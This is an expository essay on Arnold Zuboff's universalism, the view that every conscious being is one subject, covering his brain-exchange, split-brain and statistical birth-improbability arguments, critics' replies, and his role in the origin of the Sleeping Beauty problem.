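# Arnold Zuboff's "One Self": the argument from the improbability of existing, and its link to Sleeping Beauty

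## Zuboff's claim that every conscious being is the same subject

Universalism is a theory of personal identity on which every conscious being is the same subject of experience. In *One Self* (1990), Arnold Zuboff argued that there is only one person in all conscious life, and that you are that person. He held that an experience is yours because of a quality that all experience has, whichever body it occurs in. He also argued statistically that on any other view, the odds against your ever being born would be absurd. His unpublished stories about drugged sleepers and their awakenings are the acknowledged source of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a probability puzzle that philosophers still dispute.

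Zuboff, an American philosopher, lectured at University College London from 1974 until he retired in 2011. He still defends the view, most recently in *Finding Myself* (2025), which has a foreword by Thomas Nagel (Closer To Truth, *Arnold Zuboff*). Universalism is also known as open individualism, and Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* uses the two names interchangeably. Daniel Kolak used the term open individualism in *I Am You* (2004) for the view that there is one subject who is everyone. He contrasted it with closed individualism, on which each person has a separate identity that lasts through change, and empty individualism, on which no single subject lasts through a life.

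### The ordinary view

Most people would say that for you to exist, rather than somebody else, there had to be a particular body, origin or mind. On what Zuboff calls the ordinary view, each person is a distinct subject who exists only if conditions of this kind hold.

He analyses those conditions with two terms from logic. A type is a repeatable pattern, such as a novel, and a token is one instance of it, such as a printed copy. Identical twins share a biological type, but on the ordinary view they would still be two persons even if every later detail of their minds matched too, because each consists of different matter. The right matter is not enough either, because you would never have lived if the atoms that went to form you had stayed scattered in food that your mother never ate. On this view, you exist only if the right pattern and the right parcel of matter come together, which Zuboff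 calls a type-token match.

The ordinary view has many versions. Madden (2024), in *Personal Identity and the Self*, defends a current one called animalism, the claim that each of us is a certain animal. The argument is that wherever we go, some animals go too, and the simplest explanation is that we are those animals. An animal is a token, a single living thing with a single history. If animalism is true, your neighbour is a different subject from you because your neighbour is a different animal.

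### Exchanging brains a quarter at a time

Zuboff traces his first argument to the autumn of 1961, his first term of high school, when a friend mentioned a report that Soviet scientists were trying to exchange the brains of dogs. Suppose two brains lie at opposite ends of an operating table. One is yours, and the other duplicates it in every detail, including its memories. A scientist uses electrodes to give both brains exactly the stimulation yours would be getting if it were still in your head, so nothing seems to you to have changed. One would naturally count two subjects with exactly similar experiences, as one would count two ashtrays of the same design on a coffee table.

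Now the scientist swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the other, so quickly that it doesn't disturb the activity of either brain. Surely moving a quarter of your material doesn't move you to the far end of the table. It doesn't make you three-quarters yourself either, so you are still wholly where you were. The same reasoning applies to the second, third and fourth quarters, so you are still there after all four swaps.

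Yet all the matter that was on the left is now on the right, and vice versa. If the scientist had swapped the two whole brains at once, the final arrangement would have been the same, but we would have said that you moved with your brain. The two procedures differ only in their history, and Zuboff finds it very implausible that history could determine which side you end up on. He concludes that there was only ever one subject, you, having a single experience in both brains from the beginning.

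Zuboff explains this with a novel and its copies. Suppose you put two copies of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* side by side, cut each down the spine at the same page, and exchange the first halves, as Zuboff did in front of audiences. This alters the identity of the copies, since half of the left-hand one is now on the right, but it does nothing to the novel or to Huckleberry Finn, because there was only one of each throughout. If you burned either copy, both would carry on in the other. People who had never seen more than one copy of any book might fail to notice that a novel and its copy follow different rules. Zuboff thinks we are in that position with experience, and have mistaken something that follows the rules of a novel for something that follows the rules of a copy.

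The analogy makes the conclusion intelligible but does not show that subjects are like novels. An animalist will say that they are like copies of a novel. Madden remarks that we do not think of an animal as something that could be wholly in two places at once, as a universal can.

An opponent can also resist the argument earlier, by insisting that history does decide the matter. Madden discusses the ancient puzzle of the Ship of Theseus. If sailors replace a ship's planks one by one while it stays in service, the ship in service is plausibly still the original, even if somebody builds another ship from the old planks. If the old planks had instead lain scattered for a while, and no replacement ship existed, putting them back together would plausibly have restored the original. So whether the same planks in the same arrangement made up the original ship or a new one would depend on their history.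 Madden's general account of persistence gives a reason why history should count, since it holds that an object continues along a path because of causal processes running along that path. In the quarter-by-quarter exchange, a working brain stays put and absorbs new parts, much as a body absorbs food, whereas in the sudden exchange the working brain itself moves.

This is a good reply, but it raises an awkward question about where the change happens. If exchanging a quarter at once leaves you in place and exchanging the whole at once moves you, some fraction in between must mark the change. We can accept a vague boundary for brains and ships and say "half here, half there", but Zuboff thinks nobody can say that about the subject of an experience. So the exchange is a problem for anyone who believes both that you go where your brain goes and that your presence never comes in degrees. Someone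 who gives up the second belief can keep the ordinary view.

Nick Bostrom also directly disagrees with Zuboff about the number of experiences, arguing in *Quantity of experience* (2006) that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. This answer is attractive in the case of pain, because if copying a brain in agony added no further agony to the world, it is hard to see what would be wrong with making the copy. However, Bostrom treats the number of persons as a separate question, so a defender of universalism could grant two experiences and still hold that one subject has both. That would preserve Zuboff's conclusion but not his argument for it, which depends on the two brains having a single experience.

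### A concert in one hemisphere

Even if the exchange argument succeeds, it shows only that exact duplicates share a subject. You and your neighbour have different experiences, so you might still be different subjects. Zuboff therefore supposes that one of the brains on the table then registers a jab in the back, while the other registers a welcome voice. This raises the question of whether one subject can have both experiences when each excludes the other.

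He looks for the answer in real patients. Surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves connecting the brain's hemispheres, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. In experiments in the 1960s, researchers gave each hemisphere separate information. If they flashed the word "spoon" in a patient's left visual field, whose signals go only to the right hemisphere, the patient would report seeing nothing, because the left hemisphere normally controls speech. But the patient's left hand would then pick out a spoon from a set of hidden objects.

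Zuboff adapts an example of Derek Parfit's. He asks you to imagine that you can numb your corpus callosum for an evening by pressing a button. You long to hear a concert on the radio, but you also have dreary material to study, so you send the concert to your right hemisphere and the studying to your left. Zuboff asks what sort of evening you will have.

Zuboff concludes that you both enjoy the concert and suffer through the studying, and that each will falsely seem to be the whole of your evening. He reaches this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Your evening cannot be blank, because if a stroke had destroyed either hemisphere, you would have lived on through the other and had its experience, and here you have both. You cannot have only the concert or only the studying, because there is no reason to favour one hemisphere over the other. If there were now two people, each with half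 the evening, they could not both be you, because they are not each other, and neither would have a better claim to be you. Nor can you have vanished and been replaced by two strangers, since either hemisphere would have been enough to keep you going.

Some philosophers do accept two subjects. Madden discusses Elizabeth Schechter's proposal that a split-brain patient contains two overlapping thinkers, one made of everything except the right hemisphere and the other of everything except the left. Madden sees a problem if a surgeon later removes the right hemisphere. The left-hemisphere thinker carries on, but so does the original human animal, which can think with one hemisphere and now has exactly the same parts. One body would then contain two thinkers, which is hard to believe.

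Madden prefers to say that there is one animal with a disunified mind, and compares it to a football team whose two wings lose sight of each other in fog. The players on each wing may combine well, but they still belong to one team that is playing badly. Zuboff and Madden agree that one subject can have experiences that are not integrated, but disagree about why the split-brain patient is one subject. For Madden, the patient's nervous system has the function of coordinating a single animal, and surgery does not change that function. Nothing has the function of coordinating you and your neighbour. So the split-brain case supports the claim that a lack of integration need not divide a subject, but something else might still divide one. Madden finds it incredible to regard Abigail and Brittany Hensel, conjoined twins with two heads and a largely shared body, as one thinker speaking through two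 mouths. Zuboff is committed to saying that the twins, like everyone else, are the same subject.

### Immediacy

If neither the particular brain nor the integration of its contents makes an experience yours, what does? Ordinary forgetting already suggests that integration doesn't. The fifth bite of your breakfast 38 days ago has left no trace in what you are now aware of, but the experience was still yours when you had it. Zuboff says that integration can reveal that an experience is yours but cannot make it yours.

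In a later essay, *An Introduction to Universalism*, Zuboff tests the other candidates for what makes an experience yours by varying them. The experience would still have been yours if the colours before you had been different, if you had been in the middle of a wild dream, or if you had eaten different food for years, so that your body now contained different atoms. Immediacy, the first-person character that any experience has for whoever is having it, remains in every variation. A pain is yours if it hurts in this immediate way. But a pain that hurt nobody in this way would not be a pain, so every experience, in every creature, meets the condition. If immediacy is enough to make an experience yours, then all experience is yours.

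Most of these variations involve the same animal. An animalist can accept that you would have survived a different diet or a different dream and still maintain that a different animal would have been someone else. Being able to imagine being someone else does not show that you could have been. As Madden points out, you can also imagine that it is now the Stone Age, and this does not show that the present moment could have been a moment of the Stone Age. In such imaginings, "now" refers to the time of the imagined scene, and "I" refers to whoever occupies its point of view.

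Another of Zuboff's arguments starts from Thomas Nagel's remark that a complete description of the world without words like "I" and "now" would include Nagel and all his thoughts, but would seem to leave out the fact he would express by saying "I am Thomas Nagel". Zuboff denies that there is any such missing fact. The description already includes Nagel thinking "I am the subject of these experiences", and it includes the corresponding thought in everybody else. From within, each experience is the only one that is "this" experience, but none is special in a description that includes them all.

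An animalist may accept all of that and reach the opposite conclusion. When Nagel thinks "I am Nagel", the thought is true because Nagel is the animal thinking it, and no deeper fact is required. Every place is "here" to the person standing in it, but nobody concludes that there is only one place. Zuboff accepts that there are many places, times and organisms, but he claims that a difference between two organisms does not settle which of them is me. The two sides disagree about whether there is anything more to that question than which organism is asking it, and the thought experiments do not resolve the disagreement. This may be why Zuboff relies so heavily on the statistical argument, which he regards as decisive, according to Closer To Truth.

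Zuboff uses an analogy to explain why universalism could seem obviously false even if it is true. He imagines a world whose people have only ever seen one red object, and who might easily suppose that being red requires that object's shape and size. Similarly, we meet immediacy only in limited bundles of sensation and memory, one nervous system at a time, so we take the limits of the bundle to be part of what makes the experience ours. The analogy explains how we could be wrong to reject universalism, but gives no independent reason to think that we are.

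### The continuum argument

Late in the paper Zuboff generalises the brain exchange. He argues that if one of your atoms had been a different atom, or one gene in one cell had been different, you would still have existed, and the experience of that slightly altered body would have been entirely yours. The same reasoning applies to a second small difference, and to each one after it, until the series has reached every possible conscious being, so you would have been fully present in all of them.

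Zuboff denies that this argument is a sorites, although it resembles one. A sorites is the ancient argument that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must be a heap. It varies a property that matters to the distinction in question, as the number of grains matters to being a heap. Zuboff compares his own argument to a Newtonian one about a cannon. As the ball is fired faster and faster, its arc lengthens until it orbits the earth like the moon, but no speed turns earthly matter into heavenly matter, because speed has nothing to do with that supposed difference. He thinks bodily and mental details likewise have nothing to do with whether an experience is mine.

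But the ordinary view denies that, so the comparison helps only someone who already accepts that immediacy is the sole condition. Madden describes how complex things can tolerate small changes but not large ones, because they persist when enough of a cluster of causal connections holds and no single connection is essential. This concerns survival over time, whereas Zuboff asks who might have existed. A similar account of origins would still block the argument from his series, because there would be a zone in the middle where it is indeterminate whether the person would have been you. Zuboff allows such zones for tables and bodies but not for subjects, because he thinks an experience either has the quality of being mine or lacks it altogether. The continuum argument is therefore about as strong as the conviction that one's own existence is all or nothing, which many people hold, including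 many who would never accept his conclusion.

### What universalism does not claim

Universalism adds no soul or cosmic mind to the world. Zuboff compares the one subject to writing, which is the same thing in every book without being an additional book. He does not think that conscious beings can read one another's thoughts, or that their minds will ever merge. The two halves of the split brain stay as cut off from each other as if they belonged to two people. A universalist and someone who holds the ordinary view can agree on every physical and psychological feature of every organism, and disagree only about which of those features you needed in order to exist. Both think you could have existed wearing different clothes, and Zuboff thinks you could also have existed with different genes, atoms and memories.

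If Zuboff is right, self-interest should extend to every conscious being, and retributive punishment makes no sense, because the person punished is also the victim of the crime. The death of an organism would not end you as long as anything anywhere is conscious.

### Weighing evidence with odds

The statistical argument relies on a standard rule for weighing evidence. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The likelihood of a hypothesis is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. To compare two hypotheses, start with the odds between them before the evidence came in and multiply by the ratio of their likelihoods:

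posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood of A ÷ likelihood of B)

Zuboff illustrates the reasoning with coins. You walk into a room and find a thousand coins on the floor, all heads up. One person tells you that your host dropped a box of double-headed coins, and another says the coins were fair. Double-headed coins were certain to land this way, so the likelihood of the first explanation is 1. Each fair coin had a one-half chance of landing heads, so the likelihood of the second is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The likelihood ratio therefore favors double-headed coins by 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, where 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is a number with 302 digits.

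Zuboff infers that the coins are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely to be double-headed. That is right if you initially trusted the two informants equally. If you had thought double-headed coins a million times less likely than fair ones, you would divide by a million, and the odds would still overwhelmingly favour double-headed coins. With only ten coins, the ratio would be 1,024 to 1, and the same initial doubt would leave odds of nearly a thousand to one in favour of fair coins. If you had been certain that double-headed coins were impossible, their probability would stay at zero however many heads you saw.

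The same reasoning applies to universalism. The arguments about brains and hemispheres affect the prior odds, and a reader who finds the view incoherent will set those odds at zero. For everyone else, Zuboff offers your existence as evidence in place of the coins. If universalism is true, you were certain to exist as long as anyone was conscious, while on the ordinary view, he argues, your existence depended on a very long run of lucky conceptions.

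## The argument from the improbability of having been born

Zuboff begins with an account of what a coincidence is, because a result isn't remarkable just for being improbable. Some sperm cell had to fertilize the egg at your conception, and whichever one did would have beaten millions of others.

### What makes something a coincidence

A roulette wheel has 37 numbers. If the only player at the table bets once, on one number, and the ball lands on it, that is a coincidence, because the ball and whatever made the player choose that number were independent. If the player cheats by betting after the ball has stopped, the bet and the result are bound to match. If nobody bets, there is no bet for the result to match. Zuboff uses the term "the fallacy of the false coincidence" for the mistake of finding anything improbable in these last two cases merely because each number had a 1 in 37 chance.

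On this account, the same event can be a coincidence for one person and not for another. Suppose most American adults enter a lottery with a single prize, and a friend introduces you to the winner. You were going to meet the winner whoever it was, so you have no reason to be surprised that this person won. You would have a reason if you asked who won and it turned out to be the person standing nearest to you. Zuboff says the winner always has this reason for surprise, because everybody is nearest to themselves. The winner would have been the same person with a losing ticket, so being that person is independent of holding the winning ticket.

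### The sperm-cell lottery

Zuboff takes 200 million as a conservative number of sperm cells competing in one conception. On the ordinary view, if a different one had reached the egg first, your parents would have had some other child and you would never have existed. That gives you a 1 in 200 million chance, roughly that of winning the lottery. But your mother's and father's conceptions also had to turn out exactly as they did, with the same odds each time. For all three, the chance is

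(1 ÷ 200,000,000)³ = 1 in 8 × 10²⁴

or 1 in 8 septillion.

Zuboff extends the calculation to earlier ancestors in a passage from *Finding Myself*, reprinted in the LessWrong post *a brief proof that you are every conscious thing*. After 37 conceptions, your chance of existing is lower than the chance of correctly calling a thousand tosses of a fair coin. Those conceptions are your own, those of all your ancestors back to your great-great-grandparents, and those of six people from the generation before them.

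These figures understate how improbable your existence is on the ordinary view. Robert Lawrence Kuhn, host of the interview series Closer To Truth, notes that 200 million is the number of sperm cells in a single ejaculate, and that a woman is born with one to two million eggs. The calculation also leaves out the chances that your parents would meet and that the right egg would be available at the right time.

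### The hotel

Zuboff uses a story to show what you should infer from having beaten such odds. An enormous hotel has a drugged sleeper in each of its countless rooms, and the organisers of a game toss a fair coin 75 times for each sleeper. In the hard game, they wake the sleeper only if the tosses match a particular pattern of heads and tails chosen in advance. Otherwise the sleeper never wakes. Each sleeper has only a tiny chance of waking, but there are so many of them that some almost certainly will.

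Zuboff puts the chance of waking at 1 in 8 septillion, to match the three conceptions. This figure is a slip, though the argument does not depend on it. He counts each conception as 25 coin tosses, but odds of 200 million to 1 correspond to nearly 28. His total of 75 tosses has only about 3.8 × 10²² possible outcomes, and it would take about 83 tosses to reach 8 septillion.

You wake up in one of the rooms, and a visitor explains the hard game. You can only think that you have been unbelievably lucky. Then a second visitor, whom you have equal reason to trust, tells you that the first was mistaken and that the organisers played the easy game, in which they wake everybody regardless of how the coins land. Your waking was certain in the easy game and had a 1 in 8 septillion chance in the hard game, so you should conclude that the easy game is 8 septillion times more likely.

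Suppose you are an observer from outside the hotel. You choose a name at random from the full list of players, look into that player's room through a one-way mirror, and see that the player is awake. You should favour the easy game as strongly as the player does. But if the organisers had decided to show you someone who was awake, whichever game they played, seeing that player awake would give you no evidence about the game. If you overheard the player reasoning that it must have been the easy one, you should agree that the player was right to conclude this, though you could not conclude it yourself.

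Zuboff calls the corresponding inference about birth "egocentric", because each person can make it only about their own existence. *The Perspectival Nature of Probability and Inference* (2000) addresses the worry that this makes the inference merely subjective. He imagines a million players who each draw a bead from an urn, where a blue bead wins. In the hard game only one of the million beads is blue, and in the easy game all of them are. In a second hotel, a million viewers each watch a winner on television. They all watch the same winner in the hard game, and each watches a different one in the easy game. A winner holds a blue bead up to the camera and explains why it was probably the easy game. The viewer now knows everything the winner has to tell, but still has no reason to favour either game.

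Zuboff concludes that two people with the same information can rightly disagree about a probability. One could also say that the winner knows something the viewer doesn't, namely "I won", but the odds are the same. They also match what would happen if the organisers ran the game many times. For each pair of one hard game and one easy game, a million and one players would draw a blue bead and infer that they were in the easy game, and a million of them would be right.

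### From the hotel to birth

The parts of the 1990 story correspond to birth as follows.

| The hotel | Birth |
|---|---|
| The sleepers | Everyone who could have been born |
| The coin tosses | The races between sperm cells at your conception and your ancestors' |
| The hard game | The ordinary view, on which only one series of results produces you |
| The easy game | Universalism, on which you are any conscious being that results |
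| Waking up | Existing |
| The observer whom the organisers always show a waker | You, when you consider other people's births |

The last row explains why you can't use your neighbour's existence as evidence in the same way. You could only have met people who had been born. But according to Zuboff, the ordinary view ties your own existence to a single candidate, who would almost certainly never have been born. Since you do exist, you should infer that the game was easy.

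The first row is the most doubtful. It is disputed whether people who are never conceived can correspond to the sleepers, who already exist when the tossing starts.

The story also assumes that each sleeper is a different person, which Zuboff denies. If universalism is true, you would have woken in either game, so you could not tell from waking which one the organisers had played. He thinks you should still act as if it was the easy game, because more of the organisms that you are would then be right. This does not undermine his argument, because the story shows how someone who holds the ordinary view should reason about improbable awakenings, and Zuboff then uses that reasoning to try to defeat the ordinary view.

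### How much the prior matters

If you start by thinking universalism and the ordinary view are equally likely, the odds rule gives 8 × 10²⁴ to 1 in favour of universalism once you take your existence into account. But few people would start with equal odds. In the foreword to *Finding Myself*, Thomas Nagel expects many readers to find the claim "incredible, even outrageous", according to *Exploring universalism with Arnold Zuboff*, an episode of the podcast People Who Read People.

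Suppose, then, that your prior for universalism is 1 in 10³⁰. The calculation is now

10⁻³⁰ × (8 × 10²⁴) = 8 × 10⁻⁶

which is odds of 125,000 to 1 in favour of the ordinary view. The prior has outweighed the evidence. However, this used only three conceptions. If you add one grandparent's, the evidence becomes 200 million times stronger, and the odds swing to 1,600 to 1 in favour of universalism. With all 37 conceptions, you would need a prior below about 1 in 10³⁰⁷ to go on believing the ordinary view. So a low prior is not much of a defence unless it is zero. A critic who thinks universalism is at least possible has to dispute the claim that your existence would be so improbable on the ordinary view.

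Zuboff gives priors a smaller role than this. In *A Justification of Empirical Inference*, he describes two urns that each hold a trillion beads, all blue in one urn and only one of them blue in the other. Somebody picks an urn by a method you don't know and draws a bead at random, which turns out to be blue. For all you know, the method favoured the urn with one blue bead by a trillion to one, which would cancel out the evidence. Zuboff replies that such a method would have made drawing a blue bead improbable from the start, so you should think it improbable that such a method was used.

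This is reasonable for urns, where you have no idea how anybody chose, but people who reject universalism usually have reasons for rejecting it. Zuboff doesn't go by likelihood alone either. In the same paper, he considers a powerful demon who wants to give him exactly the experiences he is having. This hypothesis would make his experiences certain, but he dismisses it as extremely improbable because the demon's wishes are an arbitrary addition. Most philosophers would say he is giving it a low prior. He would say that nothing about universalism is arbitrary in this way, which may be true but needs a separate argument.

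### Why a pattern of genes or memories won't help

One reply to the sperm-cell improbability is that your existence didn't depend on those particular cells. Perhaps you would have existed wherever a certain pattern appeared, such as your genome or memories, whatever it was made of. Zuboff arrived at a companion argument against this reply in January 1983.

Zuboff asks us to consider all the logically possible patterns of genes and memories. A person who could exist only with memories of years spent flying on winged horses would never have been born. Even those memories are much closer to real life than most possible memories, which would be chaos. Likewise, most logically possible genetic patterns would never develop into anything in the actual world. If your existence required one particular pattern, you were very lucky that yours is among the few that nature produces, whereas if it required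 none, you would find yourself with whatever genes and memories the world supplied.

Zuboff compares this to a password that gets you into a room. Somebody either chose it for you from a monkey's random typing or got it from the doorkeeper. Since it is a proper word and it worked, it probably came from the doorkeeper.

This argument is weaker than the one about conception. We know roughly how many sperm cells compete for an egg, but there is no agreed way to count the logically possible memories, and no reason to think each was equally likely to be the one you needed. It is also an argument against a view that few people hold. Philosophers who define personal identity by memory are usually explaining what makes you the same person as you were last year. They don't have to say that you needed a particular set of memories to exist at all.

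### Every order of a shuffled deck is improbable

In the comments on *a brief proof that you are every conscious thing*, Yair objects that Zuboff's reasoning would imply that every card game is rigged. A deck of 52 cards can be shuffled into about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, so the order that any shuffle produces is far less likely than your three conceptions, yet nobody infers from this that the dealer cheated.

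The post's defender answers with Zuboff's account of coincidence. The order of one shuffled deck matches nothing, but if you shuffled a second deck and it came out in the same order, you would be right to suspect that this wasn't chance. Yair replies that in the case of birth, nothing corresponds to the second deck.

Zuboff imagines that a playing card is conscious. When a dealer draws a single card, an onlooker has no reason to be surprised at which card it is. But the card would rightly regard its selection as an unlikely coincidence, and could infer that the dealer had probably drawn more than one. Zuboff argues that your existence is improbable for you in the same way, even though it is not improbable for anyone else.

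But the card was in the deck before the draw and would have stayed there if the dealer had picked another. If your parents had conceived somebody else, you would not have been left over like an undrawn card. A critic can say that "the sperm cell I needed" is like the cheat's bet at roulette, made after the ball has stopped. We can identify that cell only because it won and you are here to refer to it. Zuboff answers that, on the ordinary view, you depended on that one cell whether or not it won. Both sides can accept that you would not have existed if another cell had won. They disagree about whether this singles you out independently of the result, as a bet singles out a number before the spin.

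Another commenter, FlorianH, makes a related objection using Bayes' theorem. The two views agree about which organisms exist, so the birth of a man called Joe was as likely if universalism is true as if it is false. If Joe first considers the two views equally likely, learning that Joe exists should not change that. The defender responds that this calculation starts by assuming that Joe exists, and that the evidence should be "I exist". If universalism is true, the person who says this would have existed even if Joe had not.

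The argument therefore requires "I exist" to be different evidence from "Joe exists", even when Joe is the speaker. An animalist will deny the difference, so the statistical argument does not avoid the earlier dispute about whether being me is anything more than being a particular organism.

### Only people who exist can ask

On the Closer To Truth page, Kuhn raises what he calls the obvious counterargument, which is that there is a selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Only people who came into existence can wonder why they did, so it should be no surprise that everyone who wonders exists.

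Kuhn sent this to Zuboff, who replied that he couldn't see how it helped. Somebody very lucky was going to exist, but from your perspective that person was far more likely to be someone else. You couldn't have made the inference if you didn't exist, but you do exist, so you can make it. In the hotel, too, only a player who has woken can infer anything, and that doesn't undermine the inference. Zuboff asked how a selection effect could have woken that player rather than another.

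Zuboff is right about the hotel. A selection effect makes evidence worthless when you would have had the same evidence on either hypothesis. That is true of an observer whom the organisers were always going to show a waker, but not of the waker, who in the hard game would probably have gone on sleeping and had no evidence at all. However, this reasoning depends on there being a sleeper who could have missed out. A better version of Kuhn's objection would be that, on the ordinary view, nobody was waiting to be born, so there was nobody who was more likely to be left out than born. Kuhn later wrote that he endorses the selection-effect objection but is "not at all comfortable in doing so".

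In an excerpt from *Finding Myself* on the same page, Zuboff also applies the argument to physics. The constants of nature seem to lie within the narrow range that allows life. One popular explanation is that there are many universes with different constants, and that observers can only find themselves in a universe that suits them. In his earlier introduction to universalism, Zuboff objected to Stephen Hawking's version of this explanation, arguing that our inability to observe a lifeless universe does not make it more likely that ours would support life. If you could have existed only in this universe, the others do not make your existence more likely, just as more sleepers in other rooms do not make you more likely to wake. He concludes that many universes can explain your good fortune only if you would have existed in any of them that contained conscious life. But this again assumes that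 you could have failed to exist, so a critic who rejects that assumption about conception has the same reason to reject it here.

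## From Zuboff's awakening stories to the Sleeping Beauty problem

In 1968, before the hotel story, Zuboff wrote another story about a drugged sleeper to explain why the laws of physics allow life. It contained a mistake that he didn't find until 1981.

### The roulette sleeper

As an undergraduate in 1966, Zuboff read a piece by the philosopher F. R. Tennant, who argued that a purposeful being must have shaped the laws of nature, because they suit life so well. One of Zuboff's own examples is the strong nuclear force, which holds protons together in an atomic nucleus even though their electric charges repel. If it had a long range, as the electric force does, it would pull all protons together, and there would be no chemistry. The only alternative to Tennant's explanation seemed to be incredible luck.

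Two years later, while writing a long paper about death, Zuboff thought of another, that there are countless physical worlds with different laws.

He supported this with a story in which you wake from a drugged sleep. A visitor tells you that somebody spun a roulette wheel with a billion numbers and would have left you asleep forever if one particular number hadn't come up. A second visitor says there were actually countless wheels, and the number only had to come up on one of them. Your chance of waking was 1 in a billion with one wheel, but you were almost certain to wake with countless wheels, so the odds rule favours countless wheels by nearly a billion to one. Zuboff thought we should infer the existence of many worlds in the same way.

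### Stalnaker's objection

The logician Robert Stalnaker heard Zuboff give this argument in a talk in 1974, and objected that winning a long game of Russian roulette would not show that many other games had taken place. A player who pulls the trigger thirty times, with one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, has about a 1 in 237 chance of surviving. Other games make it more likely that somebody survives, but this player's chance is the same whether or not anyone else played, so the player's survival doesn't change the odds that other games took place.

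In 1981 Zuboff realised why Stalnaker was right. His story had one sleeper, whom any wheel could wake. But on the ordinary view each of us belongs to one particular world, so the story should have had countless sleepers, each with their own wheel. More wheels would then wake more people, but your own chance of waking would still be 1 in a billion. To represent universalism, Zuboff changed the rules so that everyone woke up if any wheel succeeded, which meant that more wheels would improve your chance of waking.

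| | One world | Countless worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary view | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| Universalism | 1 in a billion | Nearly certain |

The table gives your chance of waking in each case. Universalism doesn't help if there is only one world, because if that world were lifeless, there would be nobody for you to be. Many worlds don't help on the ordinary view, because your waking still depends on your own wheel alone. Zuboff concluded that we should accept many worlds and universalism together. This was his first statistical argument for universalism, and the argument about sperm cells generalises it.

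Zuboff says only this package can solve the puzzle of the physical laws, but he first sets religious explanations aside. A designer who wanted life would have given our world suitable laws whether or not universalism was true, so the evidence would also support design. The top right cell of the table is also disputed.

### The inverse gambler's fallacy

In 1987 Ian Hacking made an objection like Stalnaker's, which became known as the inverse gambler's fallacy. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022) quote his story in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*. Someone asks a gambler to bet on whether the next roll of the dice will be the first of the night. The gambler waits to see the roll, a double six, and decides there must have been quite a few rolls already. But this roll had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six however many came before it.

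Hacking was criticizing the physicist John Wheeler's theory that the universe repeatedly collapses and expands again. White (2000), in *Fine-tuning and multiple universes*, extended the charge to every kind of multiverse, according to *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?*. In one of White's examples, hearing that someone is sick might be some evidence that Adam got drunk last night, but not if you know that the sick person is you. Similarly, more universes make it more likely that some universe supports life, but we know specifically that ours does. White argues that our universe had the same chance of supporting life however many others there are.

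Isaacs and colleagues agree with White that we can't ignore the more specific evidence, and show how strange the results would be if we did. Suppose there is either one universe or 10¹⁰⁰ of them, and all you know is that somebody reads a certain 410-page book of random-looking letters. This is nearly 10¹⁰⁰ times more likely if there are many universes. Even if your initial credence in the multiverse were one in a million, the odds would now be about 10⁹⁴ to 1 in its favour.

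White and Zuboff agree up to this point, but White concludes that our universe's fitness for life is no evidence for other universes. Zuboff concludes that it is evidence, but only if you could have existed in any of them.

Other philosophers reject the premise they share. *Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'* (2005) accepts that Hacking identified a real fallacy but denies that arguments for many universes commit it. Bradley (2009) argues in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects* that the evidence still supports many universes once we account for the procedure that selects a universe for observation.

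To explain what could be wrong with White's reasoning, Isaacs and colleagues imagine either one or two universes, labeled on the outside, where nobody inside can see. Roger lives in Universe One but doesn't know it. The chance of life in Universe One is the same whether or not Universe Two exists. But Roger can't tell which universe is his, so it doesn't follow that he should assign that probability to "my universe has life". They then apply three leading theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world. All three count the existence of life in our universe as evidence for a multiverse, though one gives no extra weight to how finely the laws suit life.

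If they are right, someone who holds the ordinary view can also infer many worlds, and the package loses its special advantage. Zuboff's revised story assumes that you are asleep at a wheel however many wheels there are. But if another universe would also bring another set of possible people, you might be one of them, and that universe could have given you a chance of existing.

### The origin of Sleeping Beauty

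In the best-known awakening story, the sleeper is certain to wake but doesn't know how many times. Researchers put you to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They wake you once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give you a drug that makes you forget it. When you first wake up, what should your credence be that the coin landed heads?

This is the Sleeping Beauty problem as Elga states it in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). In a footnote, Elga credits Stalnaker with the name and says that Stalnaker first learned of examples of this kind in unpublished work by Zuboff. Later accounts date this work to the mid-1980s and describe a game lasting a large number N of days, in which the organisers wake you either every day or on a single day that they pick at random. You forget each waking, so you can't tell how many there have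 been.

*One Self* is not a later publication of this work, though people often say it is. The 1990 paper has three stories in which you use your waking as evidence. Two are the hotel and the roulette wheel. In the third, your mother wakes you to buy *Huckleberry Finn* because one of your aunts has phoned the bookshop and found that it has a copy. Aunt Bella would have made the assistant look everywhere, whereas shy Aunt Tilly would have asked only about the book nearest the phone, so the caller was probably Bella. In all three stories you wake once or not at all, and nobody erases your memory. The abstract does mention two awakenings, but one is yours and the other is that of a duplicate lying next to you, and they don't happen one after the other.

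Closer To Truth overstates Zuboff's role when it calls him "the original formulator" of the problem, since Elga says only that Zuboff had examples of this kind. *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness* traces the problem's first mention to a 1997 paper on imperfect recall by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. According to Elga, the problem is their Example 5, where they give reasons for two different answers without choosing between them. So Zuboff had earlier examples, but Piccione and Rubinstein published the problem itself before Elga did.

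Zuboff later wrote about the problem himself in *Time, Self and Sleeping Beauty* (2008). He defended a dissertation with the same title at Princeton in 2009. Thomas Nagel supervised it, and Elga was one of the examiners. Zuboff returned to the problem in *Finding Myself* and connected it with universalism.

### Counting the wakings

Suppose a fair coin decides which version of the N-day game the organisers play. The odds are 1 to 1 before you go to sleep. If you treat the fact that you are awake today as evidence, it was certain in the every-day game and had a 1 in N chance in the single-waking game. The odds are now N to 1, so your credence in the every-day game should be

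N ÷ (N + 1)

With two days, this is 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for the single waking. With a thousand days, it is 1000/1001, or about 99.9%.

These figures match the long-run frequencies. If the organisers ran the thousand-day game 2,000 times, they would play each version about 1,000 times. There would be about a million wakings in the every-day games and 1,000 in the others. If you guessed "every day" each time you woke, you would be right 1,000 times out of every 1,001.

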